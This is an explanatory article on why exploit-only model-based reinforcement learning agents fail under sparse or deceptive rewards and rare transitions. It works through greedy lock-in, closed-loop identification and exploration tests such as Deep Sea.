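# Why exploit-only model-based reinforcement learning fails under sparse or deceptive rewards, and the rare-transition problem

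## How a model-based agent learns and what exploit-only means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will do. It then works out how to behave mostly from those predictions, so it needs much less real trial and error.

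Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer and gets reward according to how far the drawer is open. The arm has moved at random for a few episodes without touching the handle, so every reward has been zero. Its learned model predicts that the drawer will stay shut whatever the arm does, and under that model no plan is better than any other. Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2018), in *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards*, use this example to show a weakness of two robot-learning algorithms, PILCO and Black-DROPS. Both can learn to balance a pole on a cart within about a minute of real interaction, but they would have to open the drawer by chance before they could start learning to open it. The example is hypothetical. In the simulated drawer task that Kaushik and colleagues ran, Black-DROPS did open the drawer but missed a further reward.

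### The learning loop

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, for example the arm's joint angles and the position of the drawer. The agent picks an action $a_t$, for example a velocity for each joint. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $p^*(s' \mid s, a)$ and pays a reward $r(s,a)$, a single number. The star marks the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$ is

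$$J(p,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The agent wants the policy that maximises $J(p^*,\pi)$. Since it does not know $p^*$, it puts a learned dynamics model $\hat p$ in its place and repeats three steps, which Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, set out as the common framework of several current systems:

1. Act. The agent runs its current policy in the real environment and stores the states, actions and rewards in a replay buffer.
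2. Fit the model. The agent trains $\hat p$ to predict the next states in the buffer and, where it does not know the reward function, trains a reward model as well.
3. Improve the policy in the model. The agent looks for a policy with a high predicted return, without touching the real environment, and goes back to step 1.

When states and actions are few, fitting the model is a matter of counting. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate

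$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''} n(s,a,s'')},$$

where $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that $s'$ followed action $a$ in state $s$. If the agent has tried the action and $s'$ has never followed, the estimate is exactly zero. If it has never tried the action at all, the formula gives zero divided by zero and the model needs some default. Larger problems call for models that generalise, and these fill the gap by extrapolating from similar states. For the arm that probably means a drawer that stays shut, because it has stayed shut everywhere else.

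The policy step comes in two forms. A planner simulates many action sequences from the current state, executes the first action of the best one, and plans again at the next step. The alternative is to train a policy network on imagined rollouts, sequences of states and rewards that the model generates. (Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, keeps the word "trajectory" for real sequences and "rollout" for imagined ones.) Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, takes the second route. One network, the actor, chooses actions inside the rollout, and another, the critic, estimates the return still to come. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the training target as

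$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\, V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $V(z_{t+1})$ is the critic's estimate at the next imagined state $z_{t+1}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to predicted rewards further along the rollout instead of to the critic. The critic matters because the rollouts are short. In the third generation of Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, the prediction horizon is 16 steps, and the critic stands in for everything after that. It also gets some training, at a lower weight, on real sequences from the buffer. Every term in the target therefore comes from the model or from past data. If an open drawer appears in neither, the actor has nothing to pull it towards the handle.

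### Uncertainty and the main kinds of model

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment. If a latch sticks on one pull in ten, it will keep doing so no matter how many pulls are in the buffer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more data removes it. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on exploration guided by epistemic uncertainty, ties it to familiarity: the agent has the most to learn where it has the least experience. An arm that has never pulled the handle has epistemic uncertainty about what a pull does, even if the drawer is perfectly reliable.

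The main model families differ in how well they keep the two apart:

- Gaussian processes put a probability distribution over possible dynamics functions and return a mean and a variance for each prediction. They work well with little data and become expensive with a lot of it.
- Ensembles of neural networks consist of several networks that learn from the same data. Their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and they scale to larger problems, though the estimate often needs recalibrating.
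- Latent world models, such as Dreamer, compress images or other observations into a compact internal state and make their predictions there.

PILCO and Black-DROPS model the dynamics with Gaussian processes. A world model is a dynamics model that also learns its own state representation, usually from images. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) records a narrower use of the term, for a transition function plus a reward predictor, and a much broader one that includes general-purpose simulators. In one variant of the learning loop, Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) learned to obtain diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* purely from recorded play. An agent trained this way cannot act in the environment while it learns, so the recordings must already contain any rare event it needs.

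### The exploit-only rule

Let $\mathcal{D}_n$ be the replay buffer after $n$ episodes, and let $P(p \mid \mathcal{D}_n)$ be the probability that the agent gives to each possible dynamics model $p$ in the light of that data. An exploit-only agent, also called greedy, chooses

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P(p \mid \mathcal{D}_n)}\big[J(p,\pi)\big].$$

A simpler version uses one best estimate and maximises $J(\hat p_n,\pi)$. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) classes both as greedy planning. The averaging version counts as greedy because, although it averages over uncertainty, it does not reward a policy for reducing it.

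Suppose the arm's model gives the handle a 5% chance of working. A working handle gives a reward of 10 per episode, and each pull carries a penalty of 1 for motor effort. The expected return of pulling is $0.05 \times 10 - 1 = -0.5$, so the exploit-only arm stays still in this episode and every later one. But if 100 episodes remain and a single pull would show whether the handle works, pulling once and continuing only if the drawer opens has an expected total return of $0.05 \times 900 - 0.95 \times 1$, or about 44. The exploit-only rule doesn't account for this total because it scores each policy only by its return in the coming episode.

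Sukhija and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus to the reward proportional to the model's epistemic uncertainty. If the bonus has zero weight, their algorithm becomes the exploit-only agent again. Control engineers use an older term, certainty equivalence, for acting as if the current estimate were true. Mete and colleagues point out that an agent that acts this way can settle on a suboptimal policy that fits its own data perfectly.

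Few practical agents are strictly exploit-only. Most add random action noise or an entropy bonus, which is a small reward for spreading probability over several actions. Hafner and colleagues give the entropy term a fixed weight of $\eta = 3 \times 10^{-4}$ and scale large returns down to a range of about one. In a single decision, the best trade-off between return and entropy makes each action's probability proportional to $\exp(\text{return}/\eta)$. An action whose scaled return is just 0.001 below the best has about one twenty-eighth of the best action's probability. If all returns are equal, as they are for the arm, only the entropy term affects the choice, and the arm moves at random.

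In both cases, the agent has no preference for what it has yet to learn. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) finds that the exponential rule has this flaw because its probabilities depend on the estimated rewards and ignore how uncertain those estimates are. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) shows the consequence in a choice among $N$ actions. One action is uncertain and has an expected reward of zero, while the others all appear to have rewards close to 1. When there are many of these other actions, the agent is very unlikely to try the one that would teach it something. Noise also changes at every step, so a robot arm that moves towards the handle may well move back a moment later.

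For reasons like these, *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) puts random action noise in the same class as greedy exploitation. "Nearly exploit-only" seems the fairest label, because noise brings in new data, which is sometimes enough. Hafner and colleagues' agent, which had only an entropy term for exploration, collected diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, a task with sparse rewards and a long time horizon. However, Mete and colleagues find that this kind of exploration is often insufficient when rewards are sparse.

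Exploit-only behaviour differs from model exploitation, in which a policy scores well in the model by using the model's errors. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) treats model exploitation as an overestimate of the expected return. An exploit-only agent can fail without this overestimate, because its predictions may be right for everything it does and it can still miss a better policy that it never tries.

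### Sparse rewards, deceptive rewards and rare transitions

A sparse reward is zero, or constant, almost everywhere. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) measures sparsity by reward density, the share of all possible transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward. A task has sparse rewards when this density is above zero but far below one. The definition sets no cut-off, so it ranks tasks by sparsity rather than classifying them as sparse or not. According to the same paper, sparsity alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

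A deceptive reward does vary, but its nearby improvements lead away from the best behaviour. If a robot in a maze earns reward for its straight-line closeness to the exit, it can do better and better all the way into a dead end beside the exit wall. The way out begins with steps that lower the reward. (The word has nothing to do with an agent deceiving anyone.)

Either kind of reward does most harm when the good outcome hangs on a rare transition, a change of state that appears seldom or never in the agent's data. Rarity has two causes, and a product separates them. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The transition to $s'$ then turns up at a rate of

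$$d_\pi(s,a)\; p^*(s' \mid s,a)$$

per step. The rate is low if the agent seldom reaches the state and action, or if the outcome is improbable even there.

Suppose two arms each take 10,000 steps. One pulls the handle on an average of one step in 10,000, and the drawer always opens. The other pulls on one step in ten, but a stiff latch gives way only once in 1,000 pulls. Both arms therefore open the drawer on an average of one step in 10,000. If the steps are independent, each arm has about a 37% chance of finishing without opening the drawer.

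The two cases need different remedies, though. The arm that seldom pulls has too little data on pulling. A policy that went for the handle could raise the rate enormously, and the model would learn most of what it needs from one success. The arm with the stiff latch already has about 1,000 pulls in its buffer. If all of them failed, the counting formula puts the chance of opening at exactly zero, on what looks like ample evidence. Even pulling at every step would raise its rate only tenfold, because exploration can change $d_\pi$ but not $p^*$.

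### Three hurdles

A rare transition helps an agent only if the agent encounters it, the model learns it, and the planner uses it.

In the drawer case, the hard part is encountering the rare transition. Kaushik and colleagues explain that if high reward depends on rare transitions that earlier episodes did not contain, the model does not include those transitions, so the policy search cannot find them there.

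An agent can meet the transition once without its model learning it. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes robot replay buffers with thousands of near-identical routine transitions, so training seldom samples the rare events. In one task studied by Kaushik and colleagues, the state includes a switch that flips at most once per episode. Each successful episode therefore supplies a single example of the flip, and a Gaussian process that also estimates its own noise level will most likely treat that example as an outlier. A model trained with a squared-error loss learns to predict the average outcome. If the stiff drawer slides open by 30 centimetres once in 1,000 pulls, the best such prediction is a movement of 0.3 millimetres on every pull. Large models still have this problem. *PROWL* (2026) reports that modern video world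 models look realistic over short horizons but remain unreliable on the rare interactions that matter most for planning, because passively collected data contains too few of them.

An agent can fail to use a transition even when its model has learned it correctly. An imagined rollout of 16 steps that begins far from the handle ends before the drawer opens, so the critic has to propagate the value of an open drawer back to the states where the arm starts. Moerland and colleagues describe how an agent that has found a promising region fails to return to it when each update propagates the value back by only one step and changes the network only slightly. Improbable outcomes add a sampling problem. With the stiff latch, about nine in ten batches of 100 imagined pulls would contain no opening, and the planner would score the pull as worthless in each of those batches.

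The three failures produce much the same flat reward curve, but they need different fixes. More exploration will do little for an agent whose buffer already contains data showing the drawer open, and a better planner cannot help if the agent has never touched the handle.

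## Why an exploit-only agent can settle on the wrong policy

An exploit-only agent trains its model on data collected by its own policy, then uses that model to choose its next policy. Nothing in this loop directs the agent to states where the model predicts low return, so if such a prediction is wrong, it may never be corrected.

### Why underestimates last

An exploit-only agent corrects only its model's overestimates, even if the model starts with as many underestimates. When the model overrates an action, the agent takes that action because it looks best, and each try adds data that pulls the estimate down towards the truth. The agent loses some reward until the error is corrected. When the model underrates an action, the agent chooses another, so it gets no new data on the underrated action and the estimate doesn't change.

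An exploit-only agent can settle on the wrong policy after a single unlucky draw. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, recall the standard example from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions ("arms") and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Each arm pays 1 or 0, and the agent starts with one sample of each. If the best arm pays 0 and another pays 1, the exploit-only agent never picks the best arm again, because the best arm's average stays at 0 while the other arm's average can fall but never reaches 0. With two arms that pay out 90% and 50% of the time, this happens to one agent in 20.

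### A door that seldom opens

Rare transitions make the unlucky start far more likely. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A second action, trying a door, leads with probability 0.05 to a room with a reward of 100 and otherwise gives nothing, so its expected reward is $0.05 \times 100 = 5$. The agent tries the door ten times during its initial random moves. All ten tries fail with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. The agent's maximum-likelihood model estimates transition probabilities from observed frequencies, so its estimate of the chance of reaching the room is then 0/10. The agent now expects a reward of 0 from the door and 1 from the safe action, so it never tries the door again. From then on, it earns an average of 4 less per step than it would by always trying the door.

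If one of the ten tries had succeeded, the agent would have estimated the chance of success at 10% and valued the door at 10. It would then have given up on the door only if its estimate fell below 1%, which would take about 90 further failures in a row. The probability of that many consecutive failures is about 1%.

Overestimating the same door would do much less damage. Suppose the true chance is 0.5%, so the door is worth only 0.5, and one of the first ten tries succeeds by luck. The agent then keeps trying the door when it shouldn't. But there is about a 63% chance that the next 91 tries all fail, after which the agent returns to the safe action. An average loss of 0.5 per try adds up to about 45 over those tries. With the underestimate in the original example, the agent loses more than that within 12 steps.

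Now give the agent a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown chance before it has any data, and let it use the average chance under the updated distribution. If the prior is uniform, so that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the estimate after $n$ failures and no success is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The agent therefore estimates the door's value at $100/(n+2)$. This estimate falls below 1 only after 99 straight failures, a run with probability $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.6%. This agent is just as greedy as the other one and puts no value on information. It keeps trying the door because its prior sets the initial estimate at 50, ten times the true value, and each failure lowers the estimate only a little.

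Other priors do it less well, or not at all:

| How the agent estimates the chance | Straight failures before it gives up | Probability of that many failures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, after ten initial tries | 10 | 60% |
| Prior with extra weight near 0 and 1 (beta with parameters ½ and ½) | 50 | 7.7% |
| Prior whose average is exactly right, 5% (beta with parameters 1 and 19) | 81 | 1.6% |
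| Uniform prior on the chance | 99 | 0.6% |
| Uniform prior over 200 possible next states | 0 | 100% |

The last row shows what can go wrong in larger problems. The agent knows only that the door leads to one of 200 states and treats all distributions over them as equally likely. The room then starts with an average chance of 1/200, the door seems worth 0.5, and the agent never tries it. The prior is uniform in both cases, and only the number of alternatives has changed. A neural network has no explicit prior, but its predictions about untried actions serve the same role. A network that predicts a shut drawer everywhere is probably closer to the last row than to the one above it.

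Relying on the prior for exploration can also waste many steps. If the door never opened, the agent with the uniform prior would waste 99 steps on it. With 1,000 such doors, it would waste 99,000, because the prior makes each one look attractive.

### What the agent's data can identify

Control theorists studied this problem in the 1970s. In their version the agent has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate models. At every step it picks the maximum-likelihood candidate and acts as if that were true. Mandl showed in 1974 that such an agent arrives at the true model, and at the best possible long-run average reward, if any two different candidates $p^1$ and $p^2$ in $\mathcal{P}$ satisfy

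$$p^1(\cdot \mid s,a) \neq p^2(\cdot \mid s,a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

Under this identifiability condition, every action in every state helps distinguish the candidates, so the agent learns no matter which action it takes. The room example violates the condition because the safe action gives a reward of 1 regardless of what is behind the door. Mete and colleagues call the condition highly restrictive and note that even simple bandits don't satisfy it. *Learning to Detect an Odd Restless Markov Arm with a Trembling Hand* (2021) reviews later work, in which Doshi and Shreve found a slightly weaker condition. It is unclear whether either version is enough when the number of states is infinite.

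Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, worked out what remains without the condition. They took a finite set of candidates that includes the truth, and proved that the estimate converges to a model $p_\infty$, with a matching policy $\pi_\infty$, such that

$$p_\infty(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) = p^*(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } s'.$$

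This is called closed-loop identification. The model has to match the true dynamics only along the policy that the agent follows. The theorem does not guarantee a match when an arbitrary action $a$ replaces $\pi_\infty(s)$, so $p_\infty$ can be wrong about every action the agent has stopped taking, and $\pi_\infty$ may not be the best policy for the true dynamics. In the room example, a model that gives the right reward for the safe action and a zero chance for the door satisfies the equation.

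The result also holds only in the limit, so it does not show how soon the model becomes accurate, even along the current policy. *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1982) extended the analysis to countably many states and a continuous range of candidate models, including the case where the true model is not among them. This is the normal case for a neural network, which at best approximates the real dynamics.

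The asymmetry of errors follows from the same equation. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the argument, which goes back to Kumar and Becker in 1982. Here $J$ stands for the long-run average reward. Since the model is right along $\pi_\infty$, it predicts exactly the reward that the agent gets: $J(p_\infty,\pi_\infty) = J(p^*,\pi_\infty)$. The policy is optimal for the model, so the left side is the best reward that the model considers possible. The right side cannot exceed the best reward that is really possible. Hence

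$$\max_\pi J(p_\infty,\pi) \;\le\; \max_\pi J(p^*,\pi).$$

The final model can underestimate the reward the agent could achieve, but never overestimate it. Kumar and Becker's remedy, reward-biased estimation, biases the estimate towards models in which the agent could achieve more reward.

A locked-in agent gets the return it predicted, so low prediction error on fresh data is no evidence that it has found a good policy.

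Slivkins and colleagues turned the old result into an exact test for greedy agents. They define a decoy as a model that agrees with the truth on everything the agent would observe under the decoy's own best policy, when that policy is in fact suboptimal. If the door's true chance is 5%, a model that puts it at 0.1% is a decoy, since it recommends the safe action and is right about what the safe action pays. They prove that if a decoy exists, then for some amount of initial data the greedy agent has a positive probability $p_{\text{dec}}$ of following the decoy's policy for ever. Its expected regret after $t$ rounds, $T_0$ of which supplied the initial data, is then at least

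$$(t - T_0) \times p_{\text{dec}} \times (\text{loss per round}).$$

With ten initial tries of the door, the corresponding figure is about $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ per step. If there is no decoy, the greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically, whatever the initial data. For instance, an agent that knows the better of its two actions is worth 5 cannot settle for one that yields 1, because the rewards it receives show that it chose the worse action.

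The theorem covers episodic reinforcement learning with a greedy agent that uses the maximum-likelihood model. It assumes finite sets of models, policies and outcomes, a true model among the candidates, and a limit on how much the candidates' probabilities for any outcome can differ. The proven lower bound on $p_{\text{dec}}$ can be tiny, so the theorem is stronger evidence that lock-in can happen than of how often it does. Slivkins and colleagues also find that any reasonable algorithm succeeds when there is no decoy, which makes a greedy agent's success in that case somewhat less impressive.

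Lock-in can also occur when actions are continuous. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (2017), Keskin and Zeevi study a decision maker who sets a continuous control, such as a price or a drug dose, and learns how strongly the response depends on it. They show that, with positive probability, the estimates converge to a wrong value at which the chosen control yields no more information. For example, if the response is the control times an unknown sensitivity, plus noise, a control of zero reveals nothing about the sensitivity because the response is only noise.

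Their survey of earlier work includes Rothschild's 1974 study of bandits in which the agent discounts future rewards and fully accounts for what it would learn from each try. Even this optimal agent can, with positive probability, settle on an inferior arm, because further tests may sacrifice more reward than they are expected to gain. Some risk of lock-in is therefore rational, but the maximum-likelihood agent in the room example takes too large a risk, 60%, to avoid a handful of tries that would sacrifice little reward.

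### Why averaging over models is not enough

PILCO, which uses a Gaussian process, and PETS, a 2018 planner that uses an ensemble of neural networks, both track the uncertainty in their models. Curi and colleagues still class them as greedy because both methods follow the averaging version of the exploit-only rule. The two versions of PETS differ only in how they form the average. PETS-1 draws a new model at every step of an imagined rollout, while PETS-∞ keeps one model for the whole rollout.

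Averaging predictions hides disagreement between networks. Suppose five networks predict the chance of reaching the room. Four predict zero and the fifth predicts 4%. The average is 0.8%, so the door seems worth 0.8 and the agent takes the safe action. It would make the same choice if all five predicted 0.8%, even though there would then be little left to find out. When the networks disagree, more tries might reveal that the door is worth four times as much as the safe action.

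Curi and colleagues make the point precisely by shrinking reinforcement learning to a bandit. They take a one-dimensional system with zero-mean noise, let the reward be the state itself, and let the episode last one step. The policy is a constant action $\theta$. The expected return from the starting state $s_0$ is then $s_0 + f(s_0,\theta)$, where $f$ is the unknown dynamics function. Averaging over all the models that a Gaussian process considers plausible after $t-1$ episodes gives

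$$\theta_t = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[s_0 + f(s_0,\theta)\big] = \arg\max_\theta \; \mu_{t-1}(s_0,\theta),$$

where $\mu_{t-1}$ is the posterior mean, the process's average prediction in the light of the data. The variance has dropped out altogether. All the work that went into estimating the uncertainty has no effect on the choice beyond its influence on the mean.

Suppose the process starts with a mean of zero everywhere, and the first action happens to return 0.3. The posterior mean now peaks at that action and falls back towards zero further away. The agent keeps repeating the action, even if an action elsewhere would return 5. If the first result had been −0.3, the mean near that action would have dropped below zero and the agent would have moved on. The agent explores until an action returns more than the prior mean and then stops, as the greedy agent with a uniform prior did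 in the room example.

The argument depends on the reward being linear in the state. With a curved reward, uncertainty affects the average. If the reward is flat nearly everywhere and peaks at the goal, a vague prediction puts some probability on the peak, while a confident prediction of a miss puts none there. An averaging agent then prefers the vague option when it is far from the goal. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions encourage exploration this way, but doubt that this can support a general guarantee. Near the goal the effect reverses, because a vague prediction spreads probability away from the peak.

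Averaging can even be worse than ignoring uncertainty. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a system with one state variable, $x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + \xi_k$. The controller chooses $u_k$ to bring the state to zero at a cost of $x_{k+1}^2 + U u_k^2$. It does not know $b$, the strength of its own control, and describes it with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. If it treats the mean as the truth, its best control is the first of these formulas. If it averages the cost over its uncertainty about $b$, it gets the second:

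$$u_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{a\mu x_k}{U+\mu^2}, \qquad u_{\text{average}} = -\frac{a\mu x_k}{U+\sigma^2+\mu^2}.$$

The extra $\sigma^2$ makes the controller cautious: the less it knows, the less it does. But what it does determines what it learns. With noise of variance $Q$, its new uncertainty is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma^2 Q}{u^2\sigma^2 + Q}.$$

When $a$, $\mu$, $x_k$, $U$ and $Q$ are all 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 100, the controller that treats the mean as the true value applies a control of −0.5 and cuts its variance from 100 to about 3.8 in a single step. The averaging controller applies about −0.01 and still has a variance of 99. As the initial uncertainty grows, the averaging controller's control goes to zero and it stops learning. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

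The averaging controller is optimal if only one step remains, because it can't use anything it learns from that step. Klenske and Hennig also work out a two-step case in which the controller accounts for what it will learn from the first step. The expected cost is then lowest at two settings, one on each side of zero, so the best first move is a small probe. They add that exact planning of this kind is unsolvable in practice for most problems. According to *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), many reinforcement learning algorithms avoid this difficulty by acting as if their beliefs were fixed, and therefore underestimate the value of information. Its examples include Q-learning and policy gradients, which need no model of the dynamics.

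Greedy agents can show the same passivity in a simulated pendulum task used by Curi and colleagues. The agent has to swing the pendulum from hanging to upright and is rewarded only near the top. Greedy agents succeeded when actions carried no penalty. When actions were penalized, the average gain that the models predicted from a swing was smaller than the penalty, so the greedy agent left the motor off and the pendulum stayed hanging.

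Each new policy of an exploit-only agent has an expected return at least as high as the last, given the data at that moment. Zhang (2022), in *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derives this guarantee and warns that it does not rule out a local maximum, even for linear models. Linear dynamics with quadratic costs are an exception, where greedy control does learn the best policy. The agent that stays with the safe action meets the guarantee at every step, since its expected return never falls.

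### Exploration by accident

Still, greedy agents often do learn in practice, because real models are full of errors and real actions are noisy. A newly trained network overrates some actions more or less at random. The agent tries them, finds that most are worthless, and may discover a good one on the way. The asymmetry of errors helps here, because the overestimates send the agent to new places.

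Noise can also end the lock-in in the room example. If the agent picks one of its two actions at random on 1% of its steps, it tries the door about once every 200 steps. One try in 20 succeeds, so it reaches the room after about 4,000 steps on average. With ten failures already in the buffer, the first success will almost certainly come early enough to raise the estimated chance of success above 1%, and the agent will then switch to the door. It loses roughly 16,000 in reward during the delay.

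If the door is instead at the end of a corridor that takes ten steps in a row, each of which the current policy would avoid, the chance that noise produces all ten is about $0.005^{10}$, or one in $10^{23}$. More generally, in problems with a finite number of states, random action noise can take exponentially many episodes to find the best policy, a result cited by Curi and colleagues. Noise also fails when it incurs a large penalty, as it did for the pendulum.

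Accidental exploration is enough when ordinary mistakes reach the good outcome often and with little penalty, or when reward rises as the agent approaches that outcome. Curi and colleagues found that greedy agents did as well as agents that explored deliberately on two simulated robot-arm tasks, where reward rose steadily as the arm or an object came closer to its target. When they made the reward on the reaching task sparse, the greedy agents fell behind, most clearly under high action penalties.

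A greedy agent can succeed if the task itself leads it to try every action. Slivkins and colleagues show that this happens in bandits where the agent sees some information about the situation before each choice, if rewards depend linearly on that information and the situations are diverse enough that no single action looks best for long. Earlier work that they cite found low regret when a very large number of actions are nearly optimal, because settling on the wrong one loses little reward. But if the agent can assume only that similar actions have similar rewards, the greedy approach fails in almost every case.

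Randomness in the environment is a poor substitute for variety in the agent's actions. Keskin and Zeevi find that small perturbations of the controls help prevent lock-in, but similar fluctuations in the unknown quantity may not, even though both make the data look varied. Drift in that quantity forces the agent to learn only if it moves away from the uninformative point fast enough. They also prove that limiting how much past data goes into the estimate can prevent lock-in without deliberate experiments. A replay buffer that discards old data might have a similar effect, though their theorem concerns a much simpler system and a carefully chosen memory length.

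How much information ordinary behaviour produces can be decisive. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, study a controller that knows the dynamics but has to estimate a hidden state. Its sensor gives a clear reading only when it acts strongly. A controller that trusts its estimate acts weakly whenever the estimate is near zero, gets a poor reading, and so has little reason to act more strongly at the next step. For a single state variable, the strength of this feedback is

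$$q = \frac{A^2K^2C^2\bar\Sigma^2}{\sigma_z^2}.$$

Here $A$ is the share of the state that carries over to the next step, $K$ is how strongly the controller reacts to its estimate, and $C$ is the sensor's sensitivity. The variance of the state when the controller has no readings is $\bar\Sigma$, and the variance of the sensor noise is $\sigma_z^2$.

Maynard-Zhang and colleagues compare each controller with one that fixes all its actions in advance and ignores the sensor. When $q$ is small, no controller gains more than a constant amount over that baseline, however long the run. When $q$ is large, a controller that treats its estimate as correct keeps increasing its gain over time, because its normal actions already provide enough information. In a middle range, that controller gains only a constant amount, while one that occasionally acts strongly to get a clear reading gains in proportion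 to the length of the run. These controllers are estimating a state, not learning a model, so the thresholds do not carry over to a world model. But the middle range is a clear example of ordinary behaviour failing to collect information that would be worth acting to get.

More varied data also improves the model. *Planning with Exploration* (2020) attributes stalled progress in model-based agents mainly to a gap between the returns the model predicts and those the agent gets, and finds that better exploration narrows it. Narrowing the gap is useful, but an agent locked into the wrong policy may already have a model that accurately predicts the returns it gets.

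In the bandit version of the problem, Curi and colleagues attribute a greedy agent's exploration entirely to noise and imperfections in the optimiser. If the same is true of larger agents, a more accurate model or a stronger planner could reduce exploration by removing some of the mistakes that used to lead the agent somewhere new. If an agent does worse on a sparse-reward task after either upgrade, this explanation is worth considering before looking for a bug.

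## Judging whether a task needs deliberate exploration

A designer can often tell before training starts whether accidental exploration will be enough for a task. The first check is how likely random behaviour is to reach a reward. The second is whether the rewards are deceptive, which can make a greedy agent fail even when rewards are easy to find. If a task comfortably passes both checks, deliberate exploration may add little.

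### The chance of a first reward

Take a corridor with 20 forks. At each fork one of two actions is correct, a mistake ends the episode, and only the far end pays a reward. An agent that has never seen the reward has no reason to prefer either action. It chooses at random and gets through with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

per episode. In 10,000 episodes it has slightly less than a 1% chance of seeing the reward even once, and each extra fork doubles the expected wait. Imagined rollouts don't shorten it, because a model that has learned only from failures has no reward to find.

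If $p$ is the chance of reaching the reward in one episode, the chance of reaching it at least once in $n$ episodes is $1-(1-p)^n$. This passes 95% when $np$ is about 3. A sensible budget allows for more episodes than that, since a model can fail to fit a single success, as it would an outlier.

For a real task, the simplest way to estimate $p$ is to run the untrained agent with the same noise it will use in training and count its successes. If it has none in $n$ episodes, $p$ is probably below $3/n$ (a 95% upper bound), so after 1,000 failures $p$ could still be as high as about 0.3%. If running that many trials is impractical, a designer can roughly guess the probability of each stage, given that the previous one succeeded, and multiply the guesses. If a randomly moving arm touches a peg in 1 of 20 episodes, grasps it in 1 of 25 of those, and then gets it into the hole 1 time in 100, the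 estimate is 1 in 50,000.

Counting choices can make a task look harder than it is. If a wrong step in the corridor only leads back one cell and the episode continues, an agent that moves at random reaches the far end after 420 steps on average. The exponential wait comes from mistakes the agent cannot undo within the episode.

*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) gives a simple example in which random action noise makes regret grow exponentially with the number of states, whatever features the agent uses to generalise between them. The agent steps left or right along a long chain of states. Until it first reaches the far end, it estimates both directions to be equally good, so both common kinds of noise, an occasional random action and the exponential rule described earlier, amount to choosing uniformly at random.

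*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares exploration methods on a harder version called Deep Sea. A diver starts at the top left of an $N \times N$ grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure, with a reward of $1$, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The diver reaches the chest only by moving right at every step, and each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. With random action noise, the expected learning time is on the order of $2^N$ episodes, or about $10^{15}$ for $N = 50$. An agent that assumes there is treasure until it learns otherwise needs at most $N$ episodes.

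A strictly greedy agent does worse than the noisy one. It values the chest at zero, the average of treasure and bomb, so the penalty for the journey determines its choice. In the first episode it doesn't know which action moves right, so it guesses and has one chance in $2^N$ of reaching the chest. After that episode it knows how to avoid the penalty at the first step, so it always goes left. Osband and colleagues list its expected learning time as infinite.

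Deep Sea also works as a quick test of a finished agent. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) provides an open-source version with grid sizes from 10 to 50 and a limit of 10,000 episodes. Within that limit, an agent acting uniformly at random would reach the treasure about ten times on average at size 10, but only 0.6 times at size 14. Of the three model-free agents in the paper's comparison, only the one with a built-in exploration method kept learning as the grid grew.

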